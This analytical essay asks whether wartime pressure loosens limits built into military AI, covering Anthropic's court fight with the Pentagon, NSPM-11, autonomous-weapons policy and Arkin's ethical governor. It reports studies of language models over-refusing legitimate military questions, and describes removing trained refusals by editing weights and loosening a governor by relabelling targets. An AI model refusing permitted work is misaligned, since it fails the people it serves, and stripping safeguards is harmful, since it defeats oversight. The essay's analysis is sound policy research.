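On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that the company could interfere with deployed models. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems, and that updating the model meant training a replacement, which the Pentagon would test. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. According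 to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos that spring.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the 2018 law. The technology trade group CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

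The rulings are hard to reconcile on the facts, but both can stand because they concern different laws and penalties. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the August ruling went against the much broader measures, including the ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal that ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). After the September ruling, Anthropic was considering its options, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. No later ruling seems to have changed the position by early December 2026.

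### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Behind the invective is a serious argument that restrictions beyond the law are policy, which belongs to the chain of command. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. A company might also reinterpret its terms, change owners or back out during a war, and a commander who relies on its product would have to plan for that. If each supplier wrote its own limits, a headquarters using five models might have to follow five different sets of rules.

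The supplier's case begins with its knowledge of its own models. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail. An aircraft maker that knows its wings might break in a steep dive should not certify the plane for steep dives, even if diving is legal. Anthropic did not claim a right to stop the military from building autonomous weapons, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

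These positions are compatible, because the government can decide what its forces do while a company decides what it will sell. The court accepted this in its August ruling, since nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The conflict is over what the government may do to a company that refuses. Declining to renew a contract leaves both sides free, but threatening the company's other business makes it risky for any supplier to admit that its product is unsafe for some use.

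The government's argument is stronger when a supplier is hard to replace. If only two or three companies can build the best models and all of them refuse the same use, they have in effect made military policy. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, so that was not the situation in February 2026.

The two prohibitions should also be considered separately. The ban on autonomous warfare rested mainly on engineering concerns, so better testing could eventually justify dropping it. The surveillance ban rested partly on a belief that the law had fallen behind the technology. A company is no better placed than anyone else to decide whether that is true, and Congress is the natural body to update the law. But until Congress acts, "any lawful use" includes whatever the outdated law allows.

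The argument that a country cannot safely accept limits its enemies ignore was only a small part of this dispute. If China had adopted Anthropic's two prohibitions, Hegseth would still have objected to a company imposing them.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which addresses both suppliers and autonomous weapons. It replaced earlier guidance on AI in national security and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon.

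Trump ordered agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

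The memorandum also includes a version of the argument from unshared limits. In it, Trump complains that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, while competitors deployed theirs "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He promises to accelerate "in line with American values" and bars unlawful surveillance, and does not conclude that the United States should disregard oversight or civil liberties too. But he mentions competitors to explain why slowness is dangerous, and any review takes time.

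Readers disagreed about whether the memorandum made AI policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks it did, pointing to its requirements for rigorous testing and its ban on unauthorised surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. The memorandum does require rigorous testing, but its surveillance clause forbids only what is "unauthorized or unlawful", which adds little to existing law, and its strictest rules apply to suppliers.

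Its effect on a particular limit depends on where that limit sits.

| Limit | Where it sits | Can it block a user by itself? | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Internal order | No | The Pentagon, by waiver or rewrite |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Contract | No | Anthropic and the Pentagon together |
| Risk scores in Claude Gov | Software | No, it only keeps records | Not public |
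| Claude's trained refusals | Training | Sometimes | Anthropic, by training a new model |
| OpenAI's filters | Software that OpenAI runs | Yes | OpenAI |
| Operator's final decision on an Altius strike | Design and operating procedure | Partly | Anduril and the military |

Claude Gov already met most of this standard, because Anthropic could not disable or modify the model once the Pentagon had it. OpenAI's arrangement seems more likely to conflict with the standard. A company that runs and updates its own filters can prevent some uses, so it now needs the government's approval to keep that ability, or at least cannot use it in secret. A refusal trained into the model before delivery is harder to classify. The supplier cannot use it to intervene during a war, and the Pentagon can find it in testing and decline the model. But the memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable", meaning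 that their internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives, and lets agencies customise commercial models themselves. An agency that had the model's weights could use that permission to remove a trained refusal it disliked.

### Congress and the overdue directive

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to "issue an update" to Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast to think through the consequences. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, replied in effect that any policy would be outdated within six months, and that Congress also had to consider what adversaries were doing. Horowitz was fairly relaxed about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing into law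 the human role in decisions to use force.

The defence act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives the directive. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The duty also covers "any successor directive", so Hegseth cannot avoid it by reissuing the policy under a new number.

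The law does not let Congress block a waiver, though, and the Pentagon may put sensitive details in a classified annex. A larger gap is that if a rewritten directive exempted robot boats from senior review, the Navy would not need a waiver for them, and Congress would receive no notice.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to close that gap in June, in its draft of the defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would turn the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

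The text came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Its supporters wanted limits that a defence secretary could not remove alone. They were not asking the country to give up these weapons, since the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI.

The law kept the Civilian Protection Center open, but its staff dwindled. This suggests a weakness in the Senate draft, which relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to make sure that autonomous weapons work as intended. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without the people it needs to carry out the required reviews well.

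The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its own policy, but it is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon's judgment. At last report, in the summer, the Senate text had not reached the floor, and Liang called its path to final passage uncertain.

The deadline for the new directive passed in September, and there seems to have been no public sign of one by early December. The 2023 text, including its waiver, therefore appears to remain in force, unless Hegseth has replaced it in secret. Meanwhile, demand for autonomous weapons is growing. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one general or admiral. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets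 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo says that if Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

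## How well the record predicts the treatment of engineered limits

Officials loosened or abandoned six of the ten limits in the table below, mostly during a war or because they feared one. Three limits held. In the remaining case, Anthropic kept its terms and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. The columns cover the five questions from the opening section in order.

| Limit | Who could change it | Reason given | How long it lasted | What followed | Did it come back? |
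|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules of 1936 | Each navy or government | Merchant ships aiding the enemy; Pearl Harbor | Germany: about six weeks of war. US: hours | Both sank merchant ships without warning | Not in that war |
| British restraint in bombing Germany, 1939 | War Cabinet | German raids, then poor aim at night | Over eight months | Several hundred thousand German civilians killed | Not in that war |
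| No gas on European battlefields | Heads of government | None acted on | The whole war | Almost no use | Never left |
| Limits on bombing Afghan houses, 2009 | Coalition commander | Danger to troops | Survived the 2010 and 2011 revisions | Fewer civilians killed from the air | Never left |
| Obama's strike rules, 2013 | President | Freedom to act against spreading groups | About four years | More strikes in Somalia | In 2022, then loosened again in 2025 |
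| Proximity requirement | Defense Secretary, with the President's consent | Lost targets, weak ally | About three years | More bombing and more civilian deaths | No |
| Civilian harm programme, 2022 | Defense Secretary, except for two parts in law | "Overbearing" rules | About two and a half years | Nearly nine-tenths of staff gone | Partial plan, unsigned in August 2026 |
| Mine ban in five countries | Each government | Threat from Russia | 13 to 22 years | Too early to tell | No |
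| Senior review of autonomous weapons, 2012 | Pentagon | Speed | 14 years so far | No reported offensive use | Apparently still in force |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Anthropic and the Pentagon together | Suppliers should not restrict lawful use | Still in its terms | Pentagon chose other suppliers | Never left |

Different conditions favoured each of the three limits that held. Gas was of little use to commanders and invited retaliation. Three commanders in a row believed that bombing Afghan houses helped the Taliban. The review of autonomous weapons has rarely stopped anyone from doing something they wanted to do. In the other six cases, the people in charge had decided that the limit's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. They could act on that decision without anyone else's consent, except where Congress had protected two parts of the civilian harm programme.

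Officials will judge a limit built into a machine the same way they judge rules of engagement. But the machine may change who has to agree to loosen the limit, and who finds out when that happens.

### Arkin's weapon that checks its own actions

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an armed robot, and the US Army paid for part of the work. The robot's ordinary software would propose an attack, and a separate program, which Arkin called an ethical governor, would check the proposal against the law of war and the robot's rules of engagement before it reached the weapon. He took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

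The governor holds prohibitions, which come from the law and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the orders for a particular mission. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, so the robot holds fire in any situation its rules do not mention. The US standing rules have the opposite default. If the attack passes, the governor searches for the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

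Arkin's group based a simulation on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters and had orders to attack such groups, but its governor blocked the attack because a rule protecting cultural sites covered the cemetery.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the human controls. Before a mission, the operator must read and accept each obligation, then type their name to take responsibility. During the mission, one person can override the governor to stop an attack at once, but firing against its advice requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system shows them each rule they would break and the reasoning behind it, and the operator must tick off each one. It then reports the override to military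 lawyers and international authorities.

In the published logic, an override reverses the governor's output. This is risky because if an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack, and the governor then changes its output to "do not fire", the override turns that into "fire". A real weapon would have to record which result the operator wanted.

Arkin and colleagues took the case for an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought a leader might break the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe". But they were not sure the weapon should have one, and wrote that "it may be wise to omit it entirely", since the machine could then err only by failing to shoot. They also argued that a robot never needs to kill to save itself. That would remove a broad reading of self-defence as one of the easiest ways for a force to widen its freedom to shoot, although the robot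 could still defend nearby soldiers.

A commander under wartime pressure could often loosen the robot's limits without using the override, the most obvious route. The design stores the law of war in long-term memory, where changes need two people's permission, but it loads the rules of engagement afresh for each mission, so a commander can write looser ones. He could also leave every rule alone and either lower the certainty the robot needs before it treats someone as a fighter or raise the target's importance rating. In the prototype, a target rated two out of five justified only low collateral damage, while a target rated five justified high damage. The researchers invented those values for the demonstration, but raising a rating would loosen the limits for one target, as relabelling did for whole provinces of Yemen.

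The tests provide little evidence of how the design would perform in a war. An experimenter played an untrained user, and the system displayed the correct warnings. Nobody tested whether a tired operator with friends under fire would read those warnings. The design also assumed that sensors would eventually distinguish fighters from civilians reliably.

### Refusals in cases nobody foresaw

The prototype's cemetery rule applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural site. It has no exception for fighters shooting from behind the gravestones, although a site can lose its legal protection when the enemy fights from it. The robot would therefore refuse a lawful shot that might save a patrol. A programmer could add that exception, but would first have to foresee the situation.

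Language models generalise from training examples rather than working through a list of conditions like this. They can therefore respond sensibly to a case nobody wrote down, but their developers can't fully predict which requests they will refuse. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions from US Army veterans to 31 public models. The most cautious model refused 98.2 per cent of them, and the most forthcoming answered only two-thirds.

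These figures are close to a worst case, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and want such models never to refuse a legitimate request. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a broader test of models on military questions, found far fewer refusals; the highest rate it lists is 1.7 per cent. But the refusals tended to fall on questions with serious consequences, such as whom troops may engage or how they should treat detainees. Even a rate this low could anger a commander if the model refuses the questions he most needs answered.

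A machine's wrong refusals may also damage the limit more than an officer's would. After Ganjgal, the Army reprimanded three officers and left McChrystal's directive in place. When a model wrongly refuses, there is no officer to reprimand, so people are more likely to blame the limit itself. But engineers can reproduce a model's mistake and correct it, as Anthropic did in 2025 when Claude refused requests from a health agency. A repair that takes a day may leave the limit better designed, but if it takes six months of a war, a commander has good reason to ask for another model.

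Many of these refusals don't limit the use of force, so removing them shouldn't count as loosening. For example, a soldier who asks how insurgents hide bombs may be trying to avoid one, and a model that answers doesn't make any strike easier.

### How long a change takes

The Pentagon has already switched off one engineered limit for a war. GPS satellites used to add an error to their civilian signal to deny enemies an accurate fix. The error put ordinary receivers off by up to 100 metres. The Pentagon turned it off during the Gulf War because many American soldiers carried receivers bought in shops, according to *GPS in Peace and War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Spirent, a maker of GPS test equipment, dates the change from August 1990 to July 1991. The Pentagon could not remove the error for one region alone, so Iraqi receivers became more accurate too.

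This limit is only loosely comparable to a targeting filter, because it was meant to hinder other people, not to restrain American fire. But it shows how quickly officials can turn off a setting that gets in their own troops' way. Such a setting is also easy to turn back on. This one returned within a year and stayed until May 2000, and few of the written limits in the table did the same.

Physical changes take longer, and a user who lacks the means to make them may have to live with the limit. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, even ones Ukraine got elsewhere. Officials cited in the version carried by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2022) said the changes involved both hardware and software. The Pentagon declined to comment. Ukraine badly wanted such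 missiles, but lifting the restriction was up to Washington. The analyst Gustav Gressel told the German broadcaster DW that the United States could reverse it if it chose. The limit held during the fighting until Washington changed its mind, and in October 2023 Ukraine fired long-range ATACMS missiles that Washington had supplied. Either someone had reversed the modification or Ukraine used launchers without it.

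A lock is much weaker when its users control the key. Blair (2015), a nuclear scholar and former missile launch officer, says that until 1977 the code that unlocked American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every launch crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, the locks stayed in place for years while the crews they were meant to restrain could open them at any time.

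Trained refusals are harder to change than a setting but less secure than a lock. FitzGerald and colleagues edited the weights of a military model built on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, and its answer rate on the veterans' questions rose from 3 to 69.5 per cent. Its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2 per cent. The edited model still refused 29 per cent of the questions, but someone who holds the weights can remove most refusals without training a new model.

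A customer that doesn't have a model's weights can still change suppliers. In June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The time needed to retrain a model matters less when a rival product is ready.

### Changes that leave nothing to read

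When Petraeus revised the Afghan directive, he released part of the text, so journalists, soldiers and families could argue about it. An administrator who lowers a filter's threshold may leave no public text for them to debate.

The contracts that govern these settings are already hard to see. Full details of Google's deal are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Enough leaked for Google employees to object publicly, and Fortune (2026) reports that one complaint concerned the company's commitment to modify safety filters at the government's request. Employees could object to that clause because they had heard of it, but they may never learn of the individual changes Google makes under it.

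OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows that the record can be uncertain even when a document exists. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in papers that the Pentagon released because of a lawsuit. OpenAI says the clause came from a draft, and that it rejected the wording and signed a contract without it. The lawsuit had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the released version was the signed one, then withdrew this within hours.

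Written rules can be secret too. Obama's 2013 rules stayed secret for three years, and the rules for the Iran war are still secret. Software could leave a better record than a general's telephone call if someone logs each change and who approved it. Arkin's design did this for overrides. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, has published a proposal to repeat the legal review of an AI targeting aid whenever its model is updated, retrained or replaced. Without a rule requiring such logs or reviews, loosening a written limit will usually leave more evidence than loosening a software setting.

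### Caution that nobody ordered

In Afghanistan, battalions added restrictions to the general's directive until Petraeus stopped them. Fear of an investigation can make troops more cautious than their orders require, but it does not affect a filter. If an administrator sets a filter to pass 80% of requests, it passes about 80% regardless of which unit makes them. Loosening the filter takes full effect everywhere on the same day, whereas troops who have spent a year learning to hold back may continue to do so after their orders change.

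The same uniformity would help a commander who wanted stricter rules. At Farah in 2009, the people bound by McKiernan's directive followed only part of it. A machine that worked properly would have applied all of it, provided someone had translated the directive well.

Trained models are a partial exception, because they sometimes refuse things their developers never meant to forbid, much as a nervous major might add precautions the rules don't require. Unlike the major, a model has no career to protect, and reassurance from a general will not change its behaviour.

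People using the machine can still add caution if they have time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Cove's article describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian commander has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's model, and a legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. According to Axios, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee operators at least a few seconds through what it calls a "five-second rule". If designers built that delay into the weapon, it would be an engineered limit too, and someone would ask to shorten it in a fast fight.

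### Five years, one office or two

The table suggests that a limit is safer when more than one office must agree to loosen it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an office would agree to loosen a limit with probability 0.3 in any year. If that office can act alone, the chance that the limit survives five years is 0.7^5, or about 0.17.

Now suppose two offices must both agree in the same year, and each decides independently. The yearly chance that both agree is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the limit survives five years with probability 0.91⁵, or about 0.62.

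In wartime, the two offices are unlikely to decide independently, because the same casualties and headlines reach both. If the correlation between their decisions is *ρ*, the yearly chance that both agree is 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*. The second office adds less as *ρ* rises, and adds nothing when *ρ* is 1.

| Who must agree | Yearly chance of loosening | Chance of surviving five years |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 0.30 | 0.17 |
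| Two independent offices | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Two offices, correlation 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.34 |
| Two offices that always decide alike | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| The customer and any one of three suppliers, all independent | 0.197 | 0.33 |

The last row shows the Pentagon's position if it wants a limit removed and can buy from any of three companies. Each company is as likely to refuse as before, but the chance that at least one agrees in a given year is 0.66. Competition therefore removes much of the protection that a second office provides, even if pressure makes no company more likely to agree.

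The yearly chance would not stay constant. It would probably jump at the start of a war, and an office that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again. The calculation still helps to show what is wrong with Arkin's second key. Its holder is the operator's immediate superior, who is in the same battle and wants the same target destroyed, so their decisions would be highly correlated. A legislature or a foreign supplier is further from the fighting, but distance doesn't guarantee independence. The judges in Washington who declined to pause Anthropic's designation gave the war as one of their reasons.

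### Objections to the inference

The table helps show how limits fail, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often they do. Six losses out of ten do not mean that a limit has a 60 per cent chance of being loosened, because the table over-represents limits that people fought over, which are the ones historians and reporters write about. Many others survive without attracting notice. The 2005 edition of the US standing rules was still current in 2020, after fifteen years of war, and Morrow's much broader survey of wars also found many cases of full compliance.

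Nearly all the recent cases are American, and the American system gives a president and a defence secretary unusual freedom to rewrite policy. Israel's military also loosened its rules at the start of the Gaza war in October 2023, according to a New York Times investigation that Dawn relayed through Reuters. Mid-ranking officers gained authority to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk, and the military dropped a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day. The American record also includes cases of giving lower-ranking officers authority to strike and raising the casualty threshold. But the Israeli case, too, became known because the rules changed, so it doesn't answer the complaint about selection. Britain's air force kept tighter rules than the Americans in the same Afghan war.

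American decisions may affect more countries once allies share the software. The Cove's article says that when Australian commanders work with partners, they in practice follow whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. If Washington loosens its rules, an ally using an American model might receive the looser setting in an update, while an ally with its own written rules-of-engagement card can keep its rules.

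The limits that held are a more serious problem for the inference. Complaints about the Afghan directive were as bitter as any in this history, yet Petraeus kept its restrictions. *Petraeus Leaves Intact Highly Restrictive Afghanistan ROE* (2010) reported the decision on a military website that August. Pressure alone therefore does not predict loosening. Petraeus resisted it because he thought the limit helped him win.

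Some limits on AI similarly serve a commander's self-interest. A rule that keeps an unreliable model from choosing targets also protects troops near those targets, and Horowitz expects the military to want reliable weapons. A ban on surveillance of Americans offers a field commander no such benefit. If the Afghan case is a guide, limits that protect troops should last until the technology improves, while limits that mainly protect outsiders will be easier to give up.

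Some of the loosening was justified. Petraeus had good reason to remove restrictions that his subordinates had added, and a developer who stops a model from refusing questions about first aid harms nobody. The inference from the record is about what officials will do, so it can be correct even where they are right to loosen a limit.

Finally, commanders also tightened their rules in wartime. McKiernan, McChrystal and Allen all did so during heavy fighting, after they had begun losing support over civilian deaths. This suggests that limits follow what the people in charge believe will win the war, which is a better lesson to carry over to machines than the simpler one that war loosens limits. Where those people also control the settings, engineered limits might loosen or tighten faster than written ones as their beliefs change.

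### What would count against the prediction

The testable prediction is that once an engineered limit starts making forces lose targets or time in a war, the officials who can change the limit or replace its supplier will do so within a few years.

The prediction that wartime pressure will loosen limits built into military AI would face strong contrary evidence if officials kept a limit through three years of fighting, although it blocked attacks commanders wanted and they had the power to remove it. It would also be strong evidence against the prediction if the Pentagon accepted a supplier's narrower terms in a wartime contract when a rival offered "any lawful use". If a system's wrong refusal led to soldiers' deaths, and officials had the fault repaired but kept the rest of the limit, that would count against the prediction too.

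Those results would cast doubt on the idea that wartime pressure loosens limits at all, whether written or built into software. Showing that software limits hold up better than written rules would require a war in which the same officials relaxed their written rules but left comparable filters in place, and no such case is on the public record yet.

We learn very little from a limit that survives because nobody needed to cross it. A lack of reported changes is also weak evidence, since a changed setting may never become public. The waiver notices that Congress now receives could provide better evidence. If the United States fought a long war with capable autonomous weapons and the Pentagon never waived their senior reviews, that would count against the prediction, unless the Pentagon had first exempted those weapons from review.
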